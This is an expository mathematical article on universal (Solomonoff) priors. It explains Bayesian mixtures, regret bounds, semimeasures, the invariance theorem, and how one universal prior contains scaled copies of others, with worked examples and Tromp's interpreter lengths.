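# Universal priors that contain other priors

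## Universal priors and reference machines

A universal prior assigns probabilities to sequences of data before any data arrive, by spreading its weight over all computer programs that could produce those sequences. Some of those programs carry out inference themselves instead of describing the data directly. They hold many hypotheses, update on the data so far and predict from there. This raises the question of whether a universal prior's prediction of the next item in a sequence comes from a program that describes the data or from one that learns.

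The idea of a universal prior goes back to Solomonoff's *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), which bases the probability of a sequence on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. The paper has few rigorous results. Levin made the idea precise in his 1971 Moscow dissertation, translated as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010).

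### Mixtures of predictors

The data are bits that arrive one at a time, and after each bit a predictor gives a probability that the next one is a 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that any problem of inductive inference, including classification and regression, can take this form. Such a predictor amounts to a probability measure $\mu$, where $\mu(x)$ is the probability that the sequence begins with the finite string $x$. The empty string has probability 1, and $\mu(x) = \mu(x0) + \mu(x1)$, since the next bit must be 0 or 1. The probability that a 1 follows $x$ is $\mu(x1)/\mu(x)$.

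Someone who does not know which measure is right can mix several. Take a list $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$, give each a positive weight $w_i$ so that the weights sum to at most 1, and set

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x).$$

This is a Bayesian mixture. Its prediction $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$ works out to an average of the components' own predictions, in which component $i$ counts for

$$w_i(x) = \frac{w_i\,\mu_i(x)}{\xi(x)}.$$

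This fraction is the component's posterior share, the part of the mixture's total probability for the data so far that comes from that component. To update the shares after each new bit, one multiplies each share by the probability its component gave to that bit, then rescales the results to sum to 1 (Sterkenburg, 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*).

Suppose a prior over three hypotheses gives weight 1/2 to a fair coin, 1/4 to a coin that gives 1 with probability 3/4, and 1/4 to a source that always gives 1. The data are 1, 1, 1, 0.

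| Data so far | Share of fair coin | Share of three-quarters coin | Share of "always 1" | Mixture's probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.688 |
| 1 | 0.364 | 0.273 | 0.364 | 0.750 |
| 11 | 0.242 | 0.273 | 0.485 | 0.811 |
| 111 | 0.150 | 0.252 | 0.598 | 0.862 |
| 1110 | 0.542 | 0.458 | 0 | 0.614 |

"Always 1" leads until the 0 arrives, then drops out permanently because it gave that bit probability zero. Perhaps more surprisingly, the fair coin's share recovers from 0.150 to 0.542, because a component's share rises when the others do worse and falls when they do better. The ratio of any two components' shares, however, depends only on their own starting weights and the probability each gave to the data.

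### Log loss and the regret bound

Log loss scores a predictor by taking minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The loss is 0 bits if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was 1/2, and 2 bits if it was 1/4. Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so the losses add, and the total loss of $\mu$ on $x$ is $-\log_2 \mu(x)$. The regret of one predictor relative to another is its extra log loss on the same data.

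A mixture's regret relative to any of its components has a ceiling, and the proof takes one line:

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) + \log_2 \mu_i(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\xi(x)}{\mu_i(x)} \le -\log_2 \frac{w_i\,\mu_i(x)}{\mu_i(x)} = -\log_2 w_i.$$

The inequality holds because $\xi(x)$ is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is $w_i\mu_i(x)$.

In the example, the mixture's total loss on 1110 is 4.12 bits. The fair coin's loss is 4 bits, so the mixture's regret to it is 0.12 bits, against an upper bound of 1. The three-quarters coin's loss is 3.25 bits, so the regret to it is 0.87 bits, against an upper bound of 2. The mixture does far better than "always 1", whose loss is infinite.

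The regret bound stays the same however long the sequence grows, and it holds wherever the data come from, even when every component is wrong. Sterkenburg distinguishes this from reliability, which means that if one of the components generates the data, the mixture's predictions converge to that component's with probability 1. If a direct description of the data and a learning program both predict well, the mixture stays close to both, but the regret bound alone does not show which of them has more influence on the mixture's predictions.

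### Machines that run on coin flips

An obvious candidate for the set of hypotheses in the mixture is the class of all computable measures, those whose probabilities some program can calculate to any desired accuracy. There are only countably many, so a mixture over all of them exists.

However, that mixture is not computable. Sterkenburg gives a short version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a computable predictor could learn every computable sequence. We could then build a sequence by adding, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never learns it. So a predictor that learns every computable sequence cannot itself be computable.

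Levin got around this by enlarging the class until it contained a universal member. The enlargement starts from a type of computer called the monotone machine. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, describe it as a machine with a one-way read-only input tape, a one-way write-only output tape, and a work tape for its calculations. More input can extend the output but cannot change what has already been printed, which makes the machine suitable for producing endless sequences.

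Now feed a monotone machine $T$ with the results of fair coin flips. Its output is random, and one can ask for the probability $\lambda_T(x)$ that the output begins with $x$. This behaves almost like a probability measure. The difference is that on some inputs the machine prints $x$ and then never prints anything again, perhaps because it has fallen into a loop. Those inputs count towards $x$ but towards neither $x0$ nor $x1$, so that

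$$\lambda_T(x0) + \lambda_T(x1) \le \lambda_T(x).$$

A function with this property that assigns the empty string probability at most 1 is a semimeasure. It may lose some probability at each step. One can read the lost part as the chance that the sequence ends there. Sterkenburg is sceptical of such readings and treats semimeasures as mainly a technical necessity.

The probabilities $\lambda_T(x)$ are also lower semicomputable, which means that some program can approximate them from below. The program runs $T$ on all finite inputs in parallel and adds $2^{-n}$ to a running total for each input of length $n$ that produces $x$, skipping inputs that extend one already counted. The total approaches the true value, but the program cannot determine how close it is, since $T$ may still print $x$ on an input for which it has printed nothing so far. Levin also proved the converse, that every lower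 semicomputable semimeasure is the output distribution of some monotone machine on coin flips, so a list of the machines gives a list of the semimeasures. Wood and colleagues add a small correction to this result for the empty string.

### The prior of a reference machine

A universal monotone machine $U$ can imitate every machine in such a list $T_1, T_2, \dots$. Its programs begin with a code for a number $i$, and after reading the code, $U$ treats the rest of its input exactly as $T_i$ would. The code has to show where it ends so that $U$ can separate $i$ from the input for $T_i$. Levin wrote each binary digit twice and then added 01, so that 101 becomes 11001101. This code is two bits longer than twice the original length, and shorter codes exist.

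Feeding $U$ with coin flips gives the prior that is the subject here. $M_U(x)$ is the probability that $U$, given fair coin flips as its program, outputs something that begins with $x$. As a formula,

$$M_U(x) = \sum_p 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ and the sum runs over the minimal programs for $x$, those that produce $x$ while no shorter beginning of them does. If $x$ had only two minimal programs, one of 5 bits and one of 7, its probability would be $1/32 + 1/128$, or about 0.04. In reality there are infinitely many, and the short ones count for most. $U$ is the reference machine: it fixes which programs there are and, through their lengths, how much each one weighs.

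$M_U$ is also a Bayesian mixture. Every program that produces output starts with the code for some number $i$, so one can sort the programs by that code and sum over each group separately. Writing $c_i$ for the length of the code for $i$, Wood and colleagues obtain

$$M_U(x) = \sum_i 2^{-c_i}\,\lambda_{T_i}(x).$$

The components are all the lower semicomputable semimeasures. The weight of the machine with the 8-bit code above is 1/256. Many machines in the list have the same output distribution, so their weights add up. Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, points out that a hypothesis can therefore get its weight from either one short code or a very large number of long ones. Since $M_U$ is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure, it is one of its own components.

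The regret bound applies to $M_U$ because it can be written as a mixture. On any data, its total log loss exceeds that of a component whose machine has a code of $c$ bits by at most $c$ bits. If a 300-bit program prints the data, $M_U$ gives every initial part of the sequence a probability of at least $2^{-300}$, so its total log loss never exceeds 300 bits. It incurs a loss of at least one bit each time it gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 300 times, although an observer cannot tell when the last of these has occurred.

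These guarantees depend on a property called dominance. A universal prior, in general, is a lower semicomputable semimeasure that gives every sequence at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that any other such semimeasure gives it. The fraction may depend on the other semimeasure but not on the sequence. Levin proved that universal priors exist and noted that no computable measure dominates all other computable measures. Every $M_U$ is a universal prior, but Wood and colleagues showed that some universal priors are not of this form. $M_U$ must lose some probability after any string $x$, because some of its programs run another program until it has printed as many bits as $x$ has and then stop. A semimeasure can dominate all the others without losing any probability at the first bit, so no reference machine of this kind produces it.

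Sterkenburg proves that the predictions of $M_U$, unlike $M_U$ itself, are not lower semicomputable, so no program can approximate them all from below. The predicted probability of a 1 after $x$ is the ratio $M_U(x1)/M_U(x)$. The estimates of both the numerator and the denominator rise as the computation goes on, so the estimate of the ratio can rise or fall. A program can produce guesses that converge to the right value, but a later guess may be worse than an earlier one.

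### Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the shortest program for a string, whereas $M_U$ sums over all of them. Following Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, let $K_U(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$ and halt. For this definition, $U$ must be a machine on which no halting program is the beginning of another. A string of a million ones has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. Most strings can't be compressed much. There are fewer than $2^{n-10}$ programs shorter than $n-10$ bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of length $n$ has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. $K_U$ is not computable either. A search can turn up shorter programs for $x$, but there is no general way to tell whether it has found the shortest.

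A hypothesis, here a semimeasure $\nu$, also has a complexity $K(\nu)$, which is the complexity of its number in the list, and $2^{-K(\nu)}$ can serve as its weight in a mixture. Hutter notes that the mixture with these weights agrees with $M_U$ up to a constant factor. Solomonoff's main result about random data can also be stated using this complexity. If a computable measure $\mu$ generates the sequence, the sum over all time of the expected squared differences between the predictions of $M_U$ and $\mu$ is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant. Because this sum is finite, the differences tend to zero.

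Both $M_U$ and $K_U$ carry the name of a machine, and another machine would give other numbers. How far apart the complexities can be is the subject of the invariance theorem, which Zvonkin and Levin, in *The Complexity of Finite Objects*, credit to Kolmogorov and Solomonoff. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there are constants $a$ and $b$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + a \quad\text{and}\quad K_V(x) \le K_U(x) + b.$$

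Here $a$ is the length of an interpreter, a program prefix that makes $U$ run programs written for $V$, and $b$ is the length of one that makes $V$ run programs written for $U$.

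## How a universal prior contains other priors

The interpreter for $V$ in the invariance theorem turns each program for $V$ into a corresponding program for $U$, which consists of the interpreter followed by the program for $V$. Weighted by their lengths, these programs for $U$ together form a scaled-down copy of $V$'s prior inside $U$'s.

### Sorting programs by their first part

Write $I(i)$ for the code that stands for the number $i$ in programs for $U$. Wood and colleagues define a universal machine by the equation

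$$U(I(i)\,p) = T_i(p) \quad\text{for every } i \text{ and } p,$$

and they also require every program that produces output to have the form $I(i)\,p$. For any non-empty string $x$, the earlier decomposition of $M_U$ then follows in a few steps:

$$M_U(x) = \sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)} = \sum_i \sum_p 2^{-\ell(I(i)p)} = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))} \sum_p 2^{-\ell(p)} = \sum_i 2^{-\ell(I(i))}\,\lambda_{T_i}(x).$$

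Here $q$ runs over the minimal programs for $x$ on $U$, and $p$ over the minimal programs for $x$ on $T_i$. The first equality is the definition of $M_U$. We get the second by grouping the programs by their codes $I(i)$, which works because $I(i)p$ is minimal for $x$ on $U$ exactly when $p$ is minimal for $x$ on $T_i$. The third holds because the length of $I(i)p$ is the length of $I(i)$ plus the length of $p$. The remaining inner sum is $\lambda_{T_i}(x)$ by definition.

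This derivation holds whatever $T_i$ does. Suppose that $T_j$ is the universal machine $V$, which has codes of its own. Each program for $U$ that starts with $I(j)$ then consists of $I(j)$, one of $V$'s codes, and some further input. Together, these programs contribute $2^{-a}M_V(x)$ to $M_U(x)$, where $a$ is the length of $I(j)$, so $M_U$ contains another universal prior, $M_V$, scaled down by a fixed factor.

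Young (2026) points out in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that each machine occurs infinitely often, because $U$ can run $T_i$ from its own code, run $V$ on $V$'s code for $T_i$, or reach $T_i$ through a longer chain of universal machines.

A toy machine, which isn't universal but is small enough to check by hand, shows how the probabilities add up. Its codes are 0, 10 and 11. After 0 it prints 1s forever. After 10 it copies the rest of its input, so if the input is fair coin flips, the output is too. After 11 it runs a second machine, which has the codes 0 (copy the input) and 1 (print 0101... forever). The probability that the output begins with 11 breaks down as follows.

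| Program begins with | Behaviour | Weight | Probability of 11 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 10 | fair coin | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.063 |
| 110 | second machine, fair coin | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0.031 |
| 111 | second machine, alternating bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows make up the embedded prior. As a single component, it has weight 1/4 and gives 11 a probability of 1/8, and the product is again 0.031. The fair coin appears twice, once under its own code and once inside the second machine, so its total weight is 3/8.

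### Learners among the components

By Levin's theorem, every lower semicomputable semimeasure is the output distribution of some machine in the list. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that this class includes all computationally feasible predictors. These include predictors that learn.

Take Laplace's rule of succession. After $n$ bits, of which $n_1$ were 1s, it gives the next bit a probability of $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$ of being a 1. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, derives the rule from a coin of unknown bias $\theta$ with a uniform prior over $\theta$. A particular string with $n_1$ ones and $n_0$ zeros has probability $\theta^{n_1}(1-\theta)^{n_0}$ if the bias is $\theta$, and averaging over all biases gives

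$$\xi(x) = \int_0^1 \theta^{n_1}(1-\theta)^{n_0}\,d\theta = \frac{n_1!\,n_0!}{(n+1)!}.$$

Dividing $\xi(x1)$ by $\xi(x)$ gives Laplace's rule. Laplace assumed that the sun had risen on 1,826,213 days, so he put the chance that it would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215.

This $\xi$ is a computable measure, so some machine in the list produces it, and it enters $M_U$ as a single component even though it is itself a mixture over infinitely many biases. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, states the general fact. For every computable Bayesian mixture $\xi$, and up to a constant factor,

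$$M_U(x) \ge 2^{-K(\xi)}\,\xi(x).$$

$K(\xi)$ is often small, because a short program can describe a learner with a very large set of hypotheses. Laplace's rule takes one line.

At least two different machines produce Laplace's distribution. The first uses some of its coin flips to draw a hypothesis, a fixed bias $\theta$ chosen uniformly between 0 and 1, then uses further flips to print bits that are 1 with probability $\theta$. (A bias has infinitely many binary digits, but the machine can read them as it needs them.) The second machine has no $\theta$. Before each bit, it counts the number of 1s, $n_1$, among the $n$ bits it has printed so far, and prints a 1 with probability $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$.

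Consider the output 110. For the first machine its probability is the average of $\theta^2(1-\theta)$, which is $1/3 - 1/4 = 1/12$. For the second it is $1/2 \times 2/3 \times 1/4$, also $1/12$. The agreement is no accident of Laplace's rule. If one samples each bit from a mixture's prediction given the bits before it, the probability of getting $x_1x_2\dots x_n$ is

$$\xi(x_1)\cdot\frac{\xi(x_1x_2)}{\xi(x_1)}\cdots\frac{\xi(x_1\dots x_n)}{\xi(x_1\dots x_{n-1})} = \xi(x_1\dots x_n),$$

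because every numerator except the last cancels against the next denominator. Drawing one hypothesis and running it has the same probability, by the definition of a mixture. So no amount of output can distinguish a program that updates on its data from a program that picks a hypothesis at the start and sticks to it. In $M_U$ the two machines have separate codes, and their weights simply add.

Young's construction relies on de Finetti's theorem, which gives a partial converse. Suppose a predictor assigns the same probability to a sequence regardless of the order of its items, as Laplace's does for 110, 101 and 011. Then its distribution is a mixture over sources that produce each item independently, so the predictor is equivalent to one that draws a source at random from the mixture and runs it.

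For an embedded universal prior, drawing a program and running it is easy, since this only requires feeding $V$ coin flips. The step-by-step version is impossible because it would require computing the predictions of $M_V$, which no program can do.

### Mixtures of mixtures

Multiplying out the weights in the toy example gives a single mixture of three behaviours, with weights 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8. The second machine is no longer needed to describe it, and every string has the same probability as before. This works in general because a mixture of mixtures is itself a mixture, so an embedded prior is one way of grouping the programs.

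Programs can be grouped more finely or more coarsely. At the finest level, each program is a deterministic hypothesis that prints one fixed output. Hutter notes that a mixture over these is as rich as one over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, because the probabilistic semimeasures are averages of deterministic ones. At this level, the fair-coin component is a collection of programs that each copy out a different string. The machines $T_i$ are one level up, and above them are the universal machines, each of which can simulate all the other machines.

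A universal mixture can also be turned into a machine. A mixture is universal if it gives positive, lower semicomputable weights to every lower semicomputable semimeasure. The decomposition by codes shows that every $M_U$ is a universal mixture, and Wood and colleagues proved that, conversely, every universal mixture is $M_U$ for some universal $U$ (again leaving out the empty string). Before that, the two constructions were known only to agree up to constant factors. To build the machine, one approximates each weight from below and breaks it into powers of two. For example, a component with weight $5/8 = 1/2 + 1/8$ gets a 1-bit code and a 3-bit code, both of which start the same machine. A standard theorem guarantees suitable codes as long as the weights sum to at most 1.

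Sterkenburg (2015), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, found a gap in this proof. The constructed machine can run every machine in its list, but the list might contain only one machine for each semimeasure, and that machine may not be universal even when its output distribution is. The constructed machine might therefore not be universal either. He also shows that every lower semicomputable semimeasure, including every universal one, is the output distribution of some non-universal machine. He repairs the proof by taking any universal machine $V$ and putting it in the list in place of a machine with the same output distribution. This changes no probabilities, and it makes the constructed machine universal because it can now run every other machine through $V$.

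To describe learning from a collection of separate sequences, Young puts a prior over universal machines and mixes their priors. He proves that the result is no more general than Solomonoff's prior. If a list of lower semicomputable semimeasures includes all the universal mixtures, and every entry has a positive, lower semicomputable weight, then the weighted sum is again a universal mixture. Every universal mixture can also be written this way. The first claim holds because expanding any one universal mixture in the list supplies every semimeasure that might be missing.

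His proof of the second half has a consequence that matters more here. Let $\xi$ be a universal mixture in which the fair coin has weight 0.01. Take out half of that weight and rescale what is left:

$$\xi = 0.995\,\xi' + 0.005\,\text{(fair coin)}.$$

The remainder $\xi'$ still gives positive weight to everything, including the coin, so it is also a universal prior. In this grouping, 99.5 per cent of $\xi$ is an embedded universal prior, and taking out a smaller amount would bring the figure closer to 100 per cent. If the components of the same $\xi$ are listed separately instead, any particular embedded universal prior might have a tiny weight. How much of a universal prior consists of embedded priors therefore depends on the grouping. A reference machine fixes a grouping through its codes, and a statement such as "the branch for $V$ has weight $2^{-a}$" is about that grouping.

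Sterkenburg makes a similar argument against Hutter's claim that the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ are the best choice. Hutter's reason was that, up to a constant factor, these weights are at least as large as those of any other lower semicomputable scheme. But every universal mixture includes the mixture with these weights as one of its components. Expanding that component and adding its weights to the existing ones gives the original mixture weights with the same property. Every universal mixture therefore has the supposed advantage, so Sterkenburg considers the optimality meaningless.

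### Regrouping invariance

Hutter's regrouping invariance is a different, weaker claim. It concerns what happens when one redescribes the hypotheses and then uses the same rule to choose a new prior.

In his example, one records only whether each raven is black, starting with a uniform prior over the proportion of black ones. The first raven is then black with probability 1/2, and after three black ravens the fourth is black with probability 4/5. If one instead records black, white or coloured, with a uniform prior over the three proportions, these probabilities become 1/3 and 2/3. The predictions change without any new evidence about black ravens, because a uniform prior gives different results when a category is split. Hutter considers a standard family of priors that includes both of these. The only symmetric member whose predictions stay the same under every regrouping assigns probability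 1 to the next raven being black after a single black raven. Rathmanner and Hutter call such a predictor unacceptably overconfident.

The rule "give each hypothesis the weight $2^{-K}$" does better. Let $f$ be a simple computable function that maps detailed hypotheses $\theta'$ to coarse ones $\theta$, as when it lumps white and coloured together. Hutter shows that, up to a constant factor,

$$\sum_{\theta' :\, f(\theta') = \theta} 2^{-K(\theta')} = 2^{-K(\theta)}.$$

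The left side can't be much smaller than the right. Given $\theta$, a short program can search for some $\theta'$ that $f$ maps to it, so at least one of the detailed hypotheses is about as simple as the coarse one. The left side also can't be much larger, because its sums are a lower semicomputable way to spread weight over the $\theta$s, and $2^{-K}$ is at least as large as any other such way, up to a constant factor.

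Splitting a hypothesis into many variants doesn't increase its total weight without limit, but the constant may be large. Hutter considers an exponent of 100 reasonable, and offsetting a factor of $2^{100}$ would take a 100-bit difference in log loss. Regrouping the programs of a fixed machine, by contrast, is exact and changes no predictions.

### Why the universal prior belongs to its own class

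Hutter remarks that $M_U$ is unusual in being one of its own components. A mixture of coins with different fixed biases, such as Laplace's learner, is not itself a coin of fixed bias, because its prediction changes as the data come in.

The self-reference is harmless. If $U$ has a code of $c$ bits in its own list, then

$$M_U(x) = 2^{-c}M_U(x) + R(x), \quad\text{so}\quad M_U(x) = \frac{R(x)}{1-2^{-c}},$$

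where $R$ collects all the other components. One can delete the copy, rescale the rest, and get the same prior back. The copy's share is $2^{-c}$ whatever the data are, and it never pulls the predictions in any direction.

The more obvious candidate, a mixture over all computable measures, isn't computable, so it doesn't belong to its own class. This follows from Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic, which showed that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence.

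Laplace's rule illustrates the argument. We can build a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the rule gives a probability of at most 1/2, and choosing 0 when there is a tie. The rule starts by giving each bit a probability of 1/2, so the first bit is 0. It then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the second bit is 1. The probabilities are now equal again, so the third bit is 0. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 2/5, so the fourth bit is 1. The result is the simple alternating pattern 010101..., on which Laplace's rule has a log loss of at least one bit at every step.

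The same construction works against any computable predictor. Suppose the mixture over all computable measures were computable. Then its diagonal sequence would also be computable, and some computable measure would give that sequence probability 1. That measure has positive weight in the mixture, so by the regret bound the mixture's total loss on the sequence would be finite. But the mixture loses at least one bit at every step by construction, so its total loss would be infinite. This contradiction shows that the mixture is not a computable measure.

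Sterkenburg compares Levin's solution with an older one from the theory of computable functions. Suppose a computable function $f(i,n)$ gave the value at $n$ of the $i$-th function in a list of all computable functions that are defined for every input. Then $g(n) = f(n,n)+1$ would be computable yet differ from every function in the list, which is a contradiction. The contradiction disappears if the list also includes computable functions that are undefined for some inputs. If $f(n,n)$ has no value, neither does $g(n)$, so $g$ can be in the list. Semimeasures correspond to these partly defined functions. Constructing the diagonal sequence requires establishing that some bit has probability at most one half, and approximation from below can never establish this, because the estimate may still rise.

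### A pool of predictors that includes the aggregator

So far the components have been ways the data might arise. Sterkenburg prefers to regard them as a pool of predictors. The mixture then combines their forecasts, giving more weight to those that have predicted well, without assuming that any of them is true. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws the same distinction and cites his discussion. One can take a semimeasure literally, as a source that may stop, or treat it as a slightly defective predictor whose forecasts are still worth including.

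On the second reading, an embedded learner is a predictor like any other, and the regret bound covers it in the same way. The pool also includes the aggregator itself and every rival aggregator $M_V$. This makes the aggregator look like the universal method that Putnam ruled out, a possible method that does as well as any other, up to a constant.

The first of two difficulties is that "as well as" refers to total log loss. Sterkenburg reports that the aggregator's predictions do not converge on every sequence on which some member of the pool converges. For any two of these universal predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge with each other, even though each is in the other's pool and their total losses stay within a constant of each other.

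The second concerns membership in the pool, which requires a prior to be lower semicomputable. A predictor uses conditional probabilities, and those of $M_U$ are not lower semicomputable. Sterkenburg's proof builds another diagonal sequence. Suppose some program could approximate from below the probability that $M_U$ gives to a 1 as the next bit. The sequence starts with 1s until the program's estimate exceeds one half, which must happen because $M_U$ learns the sequence of all 1s. The next bit is then a 0, followed by more 1s until the estimate again exceeds one half, then another 0, and so on. The program makes the whole sequence computable, so $M_U$ has to learn it. But $M_U$ gives a 1 more than half the probability just before each of infinitely many 0s, which is a contradiction.

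Sterkenburg concludes that the pool is hardly a natural collection of possible prediction methods. It consists of predictors whose underlying priors one can approximate from below, and there is no evident reason for that criterion. Widening the pool to all predictors that some program approximates in the limit, even if the estimates sometimes fall, doesn't help. A version of Putnam's argument that uses the answers to the halting problem shows that this class has no universal member either.

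Being able to approximate $M_U$'s predictions in this looser sense does not help either. Anyone using the approximations would have to decide at each step when to stop calculating and announce a number. If a program makes that decision, the announced predictions are computable, and Putnam's recipe produces a computable sequence on which they never become accurate.

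## What the constant in the invariance theorem measures

For Kolmogorov complexity, the constant $a$ in the invariance theorem is the length of the interpreter that runs $V$'s programs on $U$. For priors, $a$ also determines the weight of $V$'s prior within $U$'s prior and limits the extra loss from predicting with $U$'s prior instead of $V$'s.

### From an interpreter to a limit on losses

Since $V$'s branch of $M_U$ has prior weight $2^{-a}$, the regret bound for mixtures gives

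$$-\log_2 M_U(x) \le -\log_2 M_V(x) + a.$$

If the interpreter is 10 bits long, $V$'s branch has weight 1/1024, so the total log loss of $M_U$ never exceeds that of $M_V$ by more than 10 bits at any point in any sequence.

The true cap on the regret can be lower than the length of the shortest interpreter. If $U$ has two separate 10-bit codes for $V$, the two branches together weigh 1/512 and the cap drops to 9 bits, although the shortest interpreter is still 10 bits long. Other components of $M_U$ may also predict the data as well as $V$ does, which keeps the regret far below the cap. So a small regret on some data doesn't show that a short interpreter exists, even though a short interpreter guarantees a small regret.

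The cap also limits how often $M_U$ can be badly wrong where $M_V$ is right. Suppose $M_V$ predicts a sequence almost perfectly, with a total loss of 3 bits. Then $M_U$ loses at most $a+3$ bits. Each time $M_U$ gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, it adds at least one bit to its loss, so this can happen at most $a+3$ times, or about $a$ times if $a$ is large. Hutter has a related bound for sequences with a single possible outcome. Take one minus the probability $M_U$ gives each actual bit, and the sum over the sequence is at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, times $M_U$'s total loss in bits.

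This count relies on $M_V$ predicting well throughout. If $M_V$ has large losses, $M_U$ can predict some bits better than $M_V$ and others worse. The cumulative regret can't rise above $a$ or fall below $-b$, but it can move up and down between those limits forever. Two universal predictors can therefore keep disagreeing on a sequence while their total losses stay within a constant of each other. The cap of $a$ bits applies only to losses counted from the start of the sequence. If $M_U$ is $b$ bits ahead when some later stretch begins, it can lose up to $a+b$ bits more than $M_V$ on that stretch.

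### The two directions have different costs

Running $U$ on $V$ takes $b$ bits, and $b$ may be very different from $a$. In *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, Tromp (2006) gives figures in both directions for two tiny programming languages and calls his result the first concrete instance of the invariance theorem.

In the lambda calculus, every program is a function, built by defining functions of a variable and applying functions to each other. Combinatory logic has no variables, and its programs consist of two fixed functions, S and K, applied to each other. Tromp writes S as 00, K as 01 and an application as a 1 followed by its two parts. An interpreter for this code starts by reading one bit. If the bit is 0, the next bit determines whether it returns S or K. If the bit is 1, it calls itself twice to read two programs and applies the first to the second. This interpreter takes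 124 bits to write in the lambda calculus, and another 6 bits turn it into a universal machine. For the other direction, interpreting the lambda calculus in combinatory logic, Tromp states without proof that 617 bits are enough.

If $U$ is the lambda calculus and $V$ is combinatory logic, $a$ is 130 and $b$ is 617. Tromp's theorem concerns Kolmogorov complexity, but the same interpreters can go in front of the programs that define the priors. $V$'s branch then has a weight of about $7 \times 10^{-40}$ in $M_U$, and $U$'s branch has a weight of about $2 \times 10^{-186}$ in $M_V$. $M_U$ can therefore trail $M_V$ by at most 130 bits, and $M_V$ can trail $M_U$ by at most 617.

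Variables account for much of the difference. In Tromp's code for the lambda calculus, defining a function takes 2 bits, plus a few more each time the variable occurs. Without variables, a program has to pass each value down to the place that needs it, which typically takes at least one S or K for every level of nesting. Even the interpreter for combinatory logic is shorter in the lambda calculus (124 bits) than in combinatory logic itself, where Tromp's best version takes 263 bits. His first mechanical translation took 536 bits, and better translation rules and a different way of writing recursion removed more than half of them. These lengths are therefore only upper bounds, and depend partly on how much effort has gone into finding short programs.

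An interpreter has to work for every program, so using it to translate a single one often takes more bits than necessary. For example, Tromp's usual version of the operator that lets a function call itself is 25 bits long in the lambda calculus. Running it on combinatory logic through the 617-bit interpreter would take 642 bits, while a mechanical translation takes 65. Tromp found by exhaustive search that the shortest combinator that does the same job is 35 bits long.

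### Interpreters compared with data and hypotheses

For comparison, Tromp's web page *Binary Lambda Calculus*, last changed in 2024, has a universal machine for the lambda calculus in 232 bits and an interpreter for Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language with eight instructions. He leaves the reverse, a lambda calculus interpreter written in Brainfuck, as an exercise. An entry in the IOCCC, a contest for obscure C programs, implements the same 232-bit machine in 650 bytes of C. In his 2006 paper, Tromp also mentions a universal Turing machine by the physicist Roger Penrose whose code is 5,495 bits long.

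| Programs to run | Language of the interpreter | Length in bits | Length in 8-bit characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatory logic | Lambda calculus | 130 | 16 |
| Lambda calculus | Lambda calculus | 232 | 29 |
| Lambda calculus | Combinatory logic | 617 | 77 |
| Brainfuck | Lambda calculus, with input in bytes | 829 | 104 |
| Lambda calculus | C | 5,200 | 650 |
| Turing machines | Turing machine code | 5,495 | 687 |

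These lengths are small compared with ordinary data. The 617-bit interpreter is as long as a line of print, and Penrose's machine is as long as a paragraph. A novel of 500,000 characters takes up 4 million bits as plain text, so a regret of 617 bits, spread over the whole book, would be less than 0.0002 bits per bit of text.

These constants are large, however, compared with the lengths of hypotheses. On his web page, Tromp gives a 176-bit program for the infinite sequence that marks which numbers are prime. The lambda calculus prior therefore loses at most 176 bits on that sequence, however long it runs. The bound obtained for the combinatory logic prior by going through the interpreter is 793 bits, and the interpreter accounts for more than three quarters of that. The constant hardly matters when the data are long and hard to predict, but when a short program explains the data, the constant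 can be several times the length of that program.

Views differ widely on how large a constant is acceptable. According to Tromp, Levin wanted a measure of complexity whose constants, relative to other natural measures, would be at most a few hundred bits. Hutter calls 100 bits reasonable and would perhaps even accept $2^{30}$, but not $2^{500}$. A constant of $2^{30}$ bits is about 134 megabytes, so the theorem would guarantee almost nothing about any smaller data set. Tromp's figures suggest that the low end of Hutter's range is realistic for simple languages, though they cover only a handful of languages, all chosen for their brevity or simplicity.

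### What the cap does not limit

Even a small constant doesn't determine when the losses occur. For example, we can build a universal machine $U$ from another one, $V$, by giving it 21 codes. The first twenty are 0, 10, 110 and so on, up to nineteen 1s followed by a 0. The $k$-th of these starts a program that prints $n_k$ 1s and then 0s forever, with $n_1 < n_2 < \dots < n_{20}$. The last code, twenty 1s, starts $V$, so $U$ is universal with $a = 20$.

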